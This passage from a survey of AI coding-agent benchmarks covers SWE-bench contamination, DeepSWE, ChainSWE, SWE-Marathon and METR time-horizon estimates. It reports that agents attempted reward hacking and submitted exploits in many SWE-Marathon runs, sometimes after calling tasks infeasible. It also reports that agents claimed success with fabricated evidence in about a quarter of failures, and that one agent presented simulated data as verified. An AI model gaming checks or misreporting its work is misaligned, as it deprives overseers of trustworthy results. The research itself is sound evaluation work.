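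OpenAI then tested directly for memorised answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 exchanges. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the new code and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. The latest rise in scores, from about 84% to 97%, is therefore weak evidence of better repair skills, though the experiment doesn't show how many passes depend on memory.

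OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues had chosen public projects with copyleft licences for SWE-bench Pro, hoping that AI companies would leave them out of training because these licences restrict how others can reuse the code. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorised answers on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

However, the tests had similar faults. In a later audit of the 731 public tasks, an automatic filter flagged 286 for closer inspection. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

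Some of these faults make a task easier to pass. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Agents have also copied answers they had not memorised. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored history. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

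Faulty tests therefore explain a good part of the failures on the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. But agents also pass some faulty tasks, which makes it harder to tell how many of the truly hard ones they can now solve.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE uses 113 new tasks instead of old fixes. Datacurve, a company that produces training data for coding models, wrote them for 91 active projects in five programming languages. Epoch AI reports that the solutions were never added to the public projects, so a model can't have learned them from the projects' history. It also reports that agents work without internet access and that hand-written tests check what the program does rather than how the code is written.

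DeepSWE's tasks are also larger. Its reference solutions average 668 lines, while Datacurve counts an average of 120 for SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve calls the SWE-bench Pro tasks single-file changes, which contradicts Deng and colleagues' average of 4.1 files per task. It also reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests had a false-negative rate of 25% (correct work rejected) and a false-positive rate of 8% (incorrect work accepted). Datacurve has an interest in criticising a competing benchmark, but OpenAI's audit found faults on a similar scale. Artificial Analysis now uses DeepSWE in place of its SWE-bench Pro component, according to an account of a conference talk about DeepSWE (AI Engineer, 2026).

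Current models fail a substantial share of DeepSWE tasks. *DeepSWE v1.1*, an update from June 2026, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 70%, plus or minus 4 points, at an average cost of $21.63 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 67%, plus or minus 6 points, at $7.23 per task. The highest score on Mercor's *DeepSWE* leaderboard is 71.4%. Version 1.1 removed unreliable tests and repaired outdated software packages, but the scores and ranking stayed close to those of the first version, so those defects were evidently not why the models failed.

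Claude Fable 5 solves 95% of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, 25 percentage points more than on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's larger tasks and the model's lack of remembered answers to them could both contribute to the gap, but how much each contributes can't be determined from the scores alone.

Failures on DeepSWE are partly predictable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page analyses 36,289 results from 68 agent configurations with a Rasch model, which assigns each agent one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty. When one success and one failure were drawn from results not used to fit the model, it gave the success the higher predicted chance of succeeding about 84% of the time. Part of that accuracy comes from differences in overall ability between agents.

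The SWE-Serve comparison showed that agents seldom spend more than an hour on a DeepSWE task. They can therefore fail difficult tasks quite quickly, although a run that reaches the time limit also counts as a failure.

### ChainSWE

In the benchmarks above, the agent always starts from code that people wrote and maintained. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the agent has to build on its own earlier repairs. It contains 304 issues from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains, nearly all of them three issues long. The issues in a chain affect some of the same code, and the agent works through them in the order they originally arose.

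Each agent attempted the issues under two main conditions. In one, it started every issue from code that contained the correct human fixes for all the earlier ones. In the other, it started from the code its own earlier patches had produced. Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents solved 58.9% of the issues when starting from the human-fixed code and 36.5% when starting from their own. GPT-5.5 had the best result on its own code, at 49.0%.

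The later issues in a chain were not harder in themselves. GPT-5.5 solved 61.2% of first issues, 70.4% of second issues and 75.9% of third issues when it started from correct code. The rates were 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2% when it started from its own code. In the simplest setup, agents failed 663 second and third issues when working from their own code. In 318 of those failures, the same model had solved the issue from correct code.

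*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites this comparison because it avoids the common mistake of confusing longer tasks with harder steps. An agent will complete fewer long tasks than short ones even if no step is harder, since more steps have to go right. ChainSWE uses the same issue in both conditions, so the lower success has to come from what the agent inherited.

Agents damaged their later work by making unnecessary edits and by omitting needed ones. While repairing an issue in Amaranth, a hardware-design library, one agent rewrote three files that the human fix had not changed. A later issue involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the issue named. A later repair failed because it relied on the missing changes. Among the failures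 that Jin and colleagues could trace to one shared file, omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one.

Some of these omissions are hard to blame on the agent. Jin and colleagues judge its patch against the human fix, and the human programmer may have reorganised code for reasons that the issue doesn't mention. They acknowledge that later tests can depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier issues. The chains also draw on SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and related collections, so some chains probably contain faulty tests.

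The share of chains that agents solved completely fell much less, from 20.0% when the earlier fixes were correct to 17.0% when agents built on their own fixes. So most of the lost successes must be in chains that the agent would not have completed anyway. A failed repair makes the next one more likely to fail, but agents that repair each issue correctly can usually continue.

When agents kept the full record of their previous repairs, their average success rate was 36.9%, almost the same as without it. GPT-5.5 rose from 42.2% to 46.8%, but the other six models gained little or nothing. Shortening the record with summaries made the loss from inherited code worse.

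Each attempt at an issue could last at most 30 minutes and 100 rounds. With several hours, an agent might notice and repair its earlier mistakes, or it might add more.

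## Experiments with tasks that take many hours

Agents given many hours sometimes finish projects that would take a person weeks, but on most benchmarks with projects this large, they fail more often than they succeed. The mistake that causes a run to fail usually comes early, and the agent often builds on it for a long time before any problem is visible. Most of this evidence comes from agents writing new programs or rewriting existing ones in another language, so only part of it applies to repair.

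### SWE-Marathon

Each of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, according to estimates from the engineers who wrote them. Eight tasks involve rebuilding or porting a library or tool, for example by writing a C compiler from scratch. Five require a working copy of a product such as Slack, five involve machine learning, and two involve optimising an algorithm. The agent can run for 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and isn't told the limit. Most tasks give no credit for partial success. For example, a run on the C compiler task scores zero if the compiler fails any of about 900 test programs.

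Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 26% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded in 12%, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk about the benchmark. The runs did not include newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so current scores would probably be higher.

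The average run used 27.2 million tokens, the median run 7.6 million and the longest 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens, and most of the rest was earlier history sent to them again. Runs that used more tokens were no more successful. When the researchers ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Token use also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, an openly available harness, and 4.8 million in Codex.

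### Why SWE-Marathon runs failed

GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks and picked a main cause for each. The researchers set aside 141 runs that crashed before the agent did anything and 79 with too little evidence, which left 526.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or incomplete program | 41.6% | A routine for graphics processors worked on the default input and crashed on others |
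| Time ran out | 31.4% | After three hours, a tool for analysing Java code still failed most of its functions |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% | An agent gave up on the missing features of its compiler and tried to fake the results |
| Stopping early | 7.6% | An agent submitted its compiler with two of the 780 visible tests still failing |
| Poor self-checking | 4.0% | An agent's own 34,212 checks all passed, but they missed inputs that the program should reject |

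Agents also sometimes declared a task infeasible. *SWE-Marathon* lists this as a common cause of failure but doesn't give its share. Agents that refused after a brief look at the task are included in the category for stopping early, so they make up at most 7.6% of the failures. Agents that decided the work was infeasible and then cheated are counted under reward hacking instead.

The 4.0% figure for poor self-checking counts only runs that failed mainly because of inadequate checks. GPT-5.5 found some weakness in the agent's checking in 524 of the 526 failures. Weak checking probably contributed to far more than 4% of them, but because the label fits nearly every failed run, it can't show how many would have succeeded with better checks. GPT-5.5 also assigned all the labels, some of them to its own runs, and nobody measured whether another model would agree.

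### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting it instead of doing the intended work. An audit of all 1,300 runs found at least one attempt in 13.8% of them. In 132 runs (10.2% of the total), the agent submitted work that contained the exploit, and the benchmark's safeguards rejected all of those submissions. The 15.4% in the table is higher because it is a share of the classified failures rather than of all runs.

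GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates may be higher because the audit can detect only attempts that leave traces. An exploit that left no trace could also have earned credit.

Long tasks give agents more time to look for weaknesses in the tests. Runs with attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as runs without them on the same task, so a benchmark with weaker safeguards could count some runs with exploits as fast successes. This would distort both its success rate and its running times.

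### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that achieved nothing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided 46 long tasks into subtasks and scored each one. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested sub-agents.) If *r* is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight, the score for a task with *K* subtasks is

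*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ), with *k* = *K*

A run passes if *R* is at least 0.95. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that finds floods in satellite images, and the task has five equally weighted subtasks. If the agent completes four of them and half of the fifth, *R* is 0.9 and the run fails.

Each of 17 models attempted every task once, and 50 of the 782 runs (6.4%) passed. Another 241 (30.8%) scored below 0.05, and the remaining 491 (62.8%) made partial progress. Of these, 90 were near-misses, scoring from 0.75 to just under 0.95, which is almost twice the number of passes. Kimi K2.6 passed no task but had five near-misses, the best at 0.94. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 28.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each passed 15.2%.

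These near-misses are unlikely to come from easy points alone, because the tests that agents can see carry little weight. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images. However, the low pass rate is partly due to the design, since the researchers adjusted the tasks until they were difficult for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 90-minute time limit also affected the results. Runs averaged 88.9 minutes and 239 rounds, and MiniMax M3 averaged the full 90 minutes, so the limit must have ended nearly all of its runs. Some near-misses might have passed with another hour, but others may have contained a mistake the agent would never have noticed, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

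### Runs of 14 hours and more

Two benchmarks allow much longer runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language and training a weather-forecasting model. Agents attempt each task five times and are scored from 0 to 100%. On the original version, agents averaged 11 hours per task and failed almost every one, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*. Claude Fable 5 later took first place, and the benchmark's developers reported that it worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks.

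In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped to develop, the agent rebuilds one of 25 existing programs without seeing the source code, as in ProgramBench. Its copy must produce exactly the same output as the original. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that makes the agent 6 to 49 times faster. The best copies of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

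The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, when MirrorCode came out, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to Import AI's *The bitter lesson for robotics; AIs complete week-long programming tasks* (2026). Models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that agents rebuilt some with no sign of memorisation and failed on some with signs of it. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

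Newer models can build much of a large product and still get its central function wrong. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on building 12 business applications from an empty folder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, passing an average of 74% of the checks. This isn't comparable with SWE-Marathon's 26%, which counts only complete successes. Across all models, the applications passed 79% of the login tests but only 43% of the tests that involved time. In 18 of 24 attempts at an appointment-booking service, the program offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward.

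### One failed run, step by step

The final score doesn't show when a run went wrong, so some researchers have read the records of failed runs step by step. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Most of these tasks are much shorter than SWE-Marathon's. In one failed run, GPT-5 in the Terminus 2 harness had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history Git records.

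At step 2, the agent searched for the repository and ran a command to move into it. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch, a separate line of changes in Git, and again saw no output. It then wrote every page of the website in the wrong folder between steps 7 and 22. The first visible sign of the mistake at step 2 came at step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished files to Git and got an error saying that the folder was not a repository.

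Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed the mistake. Zhao and colleagues treat the run as lost from step 6 because the agent never recovered afterward. They can judge this only in hindsight, since the agent could still have copied the pages into the repository at step 23.

### Early wrong assumptions

The website run is an extreme case of a common pattern. In the 1,184 failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point from which they did not recover, and the first visible sign of failure came at a median of about step 16. The most common decisive error, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer. Another 24.0% came from missing knowledge, and 14.9% from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. In 57.9% of the failures, the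 agent already had the information it needed to avoid the error. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels, and two people checked each one. The agents used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering questions rather than programming. In most of these runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through and stayed hidden for a median of another 67% of the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

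This second study is weaker evidence about long software tasks. Half of the runs by one of its two main systems had nine steps or fewer, and the median for the other was 33. Claude did all the labelling, and no human checked it. Some failures also weren't the agents' fault. The model provider's content filter stopped 26 of the 58 available runs of one system, and in nearly all of these the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

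Both studies infer causes from records, which can't show whether the agent would have succeeded if someone had corrected the early error. ChainSWE's comparison of inherited and correct code is experimental evidence that earlier mistakes cause later failures, at least across a series of repairs.

### Lost or compressed context

When a harness shortens the history of a long run, the agent may lose information it still needs. If the summary leaves out a failed fix or a requirement, the agent may retry the fix or violate the requirement. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that the number of steps a task needs is independent of how much text a model can read at once. An agent can complete a long task with a small context window if the harness keeps the information the agent needs.

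In *SWE-Marathon*, none of the 71 scored runs in which Terminus 2 summarised the history passed, compared with 8.9% of runs without a summary. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have passed. The summaries may be a result of the agents' difficulties rather than the cause, because agents that are stuck produce long histories, which harnesses then summarise. Agents have also rebuilt large programs using MirrorCode's harness, which compresses the history too.

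In ChainSWE's experiments, summaries of earlier repairs increased the harm from inherited mistakes. The harness also appears to affect success. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same models in three harnesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of the tasks in the simplest one and 40% in Terminus 2. The harnesses differ in more than memory, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lost context.

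Agents in long runs also repeat themselves. One SWE-Marathon run contained 877 identical tool calls in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest repeated sequences to 3.2% in those with the longest. Across a whole run, 32% of the tool calls in Terminus 2 repeated an earlier call exactly, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Some repetition is useful, such as running the same tests after each edit. Wasteful repetition, such as rereading a file for no reason, made up 6% to 18% of tool calls, depending on the harness. This could happen because the model has lost context or because it can't generate a new approach, and the cause can't be determined from the records.

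### Weak checking

An agent that misunderstands a task tends to write tests with the same misunderstanding, so its program passes them. A second model could check the work instead. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asking whether each run was already lost. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it recognised only 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. In fewer than 9% of failures, it raised the alarm before the run was lost.

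Giving the monitor the task's requirements helped most when an agent had ignored one of them. The monitor caught 22% of these cases with the requirements, up from 3% without them. The experiment shows that a checker needs the task's requirements, and that even with them it misses most failures.

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about outside checks. They estimate that an independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored would have caught the error in 74% of their runs. Setting the task's conditions in writing at the start would have caught it in 67%, checking beliefs against the actual state of the computer or web page in 43%, and a rule that stops runs without progress in 40%. These figures are judgements about finished runs, as nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The real monitor's low detection rate suggests that the 74% is too high, at least for coding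 agents.

### Poor recovery

In Zhao and colleagues' records, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error. Successful attempts to recover took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. Of the agents that succeeded, 92% responded to at least one sign of an error, compared with 37% of those that failed, counting only responses made before the run could no longer be recovered. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since a run that has gone wrong can succeed only if the agent responds.

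Agents seldom stopped after a run passed the point of no recovery. In 24% of failures, the agent noticed that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after that point. In 26% of failures, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually starting at or after the point of no recovery, so an agent's closing message is least reliable when the run has gone badly.

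In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The researchers judged that returning to a saved earlier state would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after going back. All of this evidence on recovery comes from records of runs, and neither study tested whether making agents reconsider their diagnosis would improve their success rate.

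### What applies to repair

The success rates and running times of these benchmarks don't apply to ordinary repairs. An agent that builds a product from nothing has to decide how the program treats time zones, duplicate records and invalid input. Chauhan and colleagues point out that an agent editing an established program can rely on decisions its programmers have already made. A repair also has far fewer parts that can fail. In SWE-Marathon, one wrong result among thousands of tests can make the agent fail the whole task.

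Some of the long tasks involve repair. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* includes many data-processing programs with deliberate faults that the agent has to find and fix. One SWE-Marathon task adds features to an interpreter that contains two planted bugs. Agents narrowly fail many tasks on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, which suggests that they can fix most of a faulty program and still fail on unusual inputs, although the benchmark's results also cover games and scientific work.

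Wrong assumptions probably matter at least as much in repair as in building, because a repair depends on a correct diagnosis. Agent B in the payment example lost two hours to a wrong diagnosis. An agent that reproduces the fault before editing can see whether its change removes it, a check that many building tasks lack. But this check covers only the reported symptom and can miss damage elsewhere in the program.

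Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent keeps trying to recover. A long series of failed fixes would then be a reason to question the diagnosis, which could shorten some of the longest repair runs. But a fixed limit would also stop some agents that were about to succeed, so developers would have to test it on repairs to see which effect is larger.

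## How time horizons are measured and what they show

Pass rates on long projects are hard to compare because each benchmark has its own tasks, time limits and definition of success. METR's time horizon puts agents on one scale. The longest 50% horizon grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026. Task lengths in this section are the time a human takes to do the task, not the agent's running time.

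### Choosing and timing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) presented the first time-horizon estimates, based on 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

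One of the nine-minute tasks is a repair in which the agent has to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without changing what the program does. Every task is scored automatically.

METR times skilled people, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The first estimates used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time.

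### Running and checking the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small practice set. Staff choose a suitable harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six, each with a limit on tokens and time. Repeating the runs distinguishes tasks that an agent always solves from those it solves only sometimes.

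The analysis counts each run as a success or a failure, but some tasks are scored on a continuous scale. For these, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On HCAST, the agent has to reach the target score that people were given. On RE-Bench, it has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

METR then checks the runs for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change a result. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to do the work. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because the equipment or the tasks break and staff have to restart runs.

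### Fitting the curve

METR fits a curve to each agent's results, using this formula:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and *p* = σ(0), which is one half.

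Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from 5 to 10 minutes has the same effect as lengthening it from 5 to 10 hours. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling reduces the natural logarithm of the odds of success by *β*. The curve summarises the results but doesn't explain them, and models that assume a constant failure rate predict a different shape.

Some tasks are variants of one another, and a large family of variants could dominate the fit. Kwa and colleagues therefore divide the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 variants then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

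### GPT-5 as a worked example

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR at the time estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Both were about 25% longer than the previous records, and together they are enough to reconstruct the curve.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 137 minutes, which is 5.48 times the 80% horizon, or 2.454 doublings. The slope is therefore

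*β* = 1.386 / 2.454 = 0.565,

or about 0.57 per doubling. A one-hour task is 1.191 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so the predicted chance of success is

σ(0.565 × 1.191) = σ(0.673) = 66%.

An eight-hour task is 1.809 doublings longer than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(−1.022), or 26%. The same calculation gives 86% for 15-minute tasks and 39% for four-hour tasks.

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon. A model with a horizon of more than two hours would fail about a third of one-hour tasks and complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

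### The first trend, 2019 to 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons for 12 leading models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. To find the growth rate, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × *d*

With the release date *d* measured in days, *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b* days. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, which means the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 each year. The researchers calculated a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days by repeating the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

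The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days, but were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. If their tasks suit AI models unusually well, all the horizons will be too long, but the growth rate will change little. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons were less stable.

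Better recovery from mistakes seems to be one reason horizons grew. Kwa and colleagues classified the failures in 31 runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs, compared with two for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the results, suggested that agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for each step.

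Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the trend held on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The difference may come from annotators' estimates of how long each issue takes to fix. If they underestimated the times for easy issues more than for hard ones, the weaker models' horizons would look too short and the growth too steep.

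In another test, the researchers scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. At the same task length, agents did worse on messier tasks. However, their success on messier tasks improved at a similar rate to that on less messy ones, with no sign of levelling off.

### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models could solve most of METR's tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate a horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the times for the other 26 are estimates.

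METR re-estimated 14 models. The table gives successive leading models, with horizons in minutes.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
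| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model was the same. With the slope from the worked example, a horizon of 214 minutes would raise its predicted success on one-hour tasks from 66% to 74%. Most of the changes came from the new tasks and random variation between runs.

METR also changed the program that runs the agents, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old program and 164 with the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Of the five models METR compared, only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently, and both did better with the old program.

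The larger task set lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so progress since 2023 looked faster. The long-run trend stayed the same, though this comparison used the original estimates for models from before 2023.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
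| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year with a doubling time of 196 days, about sevenfold with 131 days, and about 17-fold with 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during the first part of 2025. Greenblatt interpreted this as somewhat faster progress than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

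### Estimates for models from early 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally.

The interval is so wide because few tasks were still hard enough to be informative. According to Cotra's essay, the set contained 19 software-engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 reliably solved four of them, sometimes solved ten, and never solved the other five. The estimated horizon depends heavily on this small group of tasks, and many of their human times are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

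Growth rates based on two recent models are even less reliable. The *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 49 days from the horizons of GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (870 minutes, or 14.5 hours). The Opus 4.6 figure probably predates 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. Cotra published the figure of 12 hours two days after the correction. The journal also predicted that horizons would pass 60 hours in July 2026, which is longer than the working week reported in November.

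Forecasts based on the slower long-run trend were too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered it much too conservative.

### The November 2026 update

METR's next large revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. The new task set includes more open-ended problems and work that would take people far longer than the earlier tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete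 was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, multiplies horizons by ten each year. It is shorter than the 131 days that METR had estimated for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. The update therefore supports rapid growth but doesn't show that growth has accelerated again. Press accounts of the update, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), say that METR's original chart already showed a doubling every four months, but the figure in the original paper was seven months.

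Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027. This assumes that the new tasks are comparable with the old ones and that growth continues at the same rate. The human times are also less certain for the longer tasks, because most of the times in the new set are estimates.

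METR also uses evidence other than time horizons to assess new models. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results are easy to check. METR based this judgement mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so a programmer can measure each improvement directly.

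### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also tested agents on work that has no quick, automatic measure of success. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models have improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models "borderline above the bar". Evidently a design could be close to METR's standard and still not be good enough to use.

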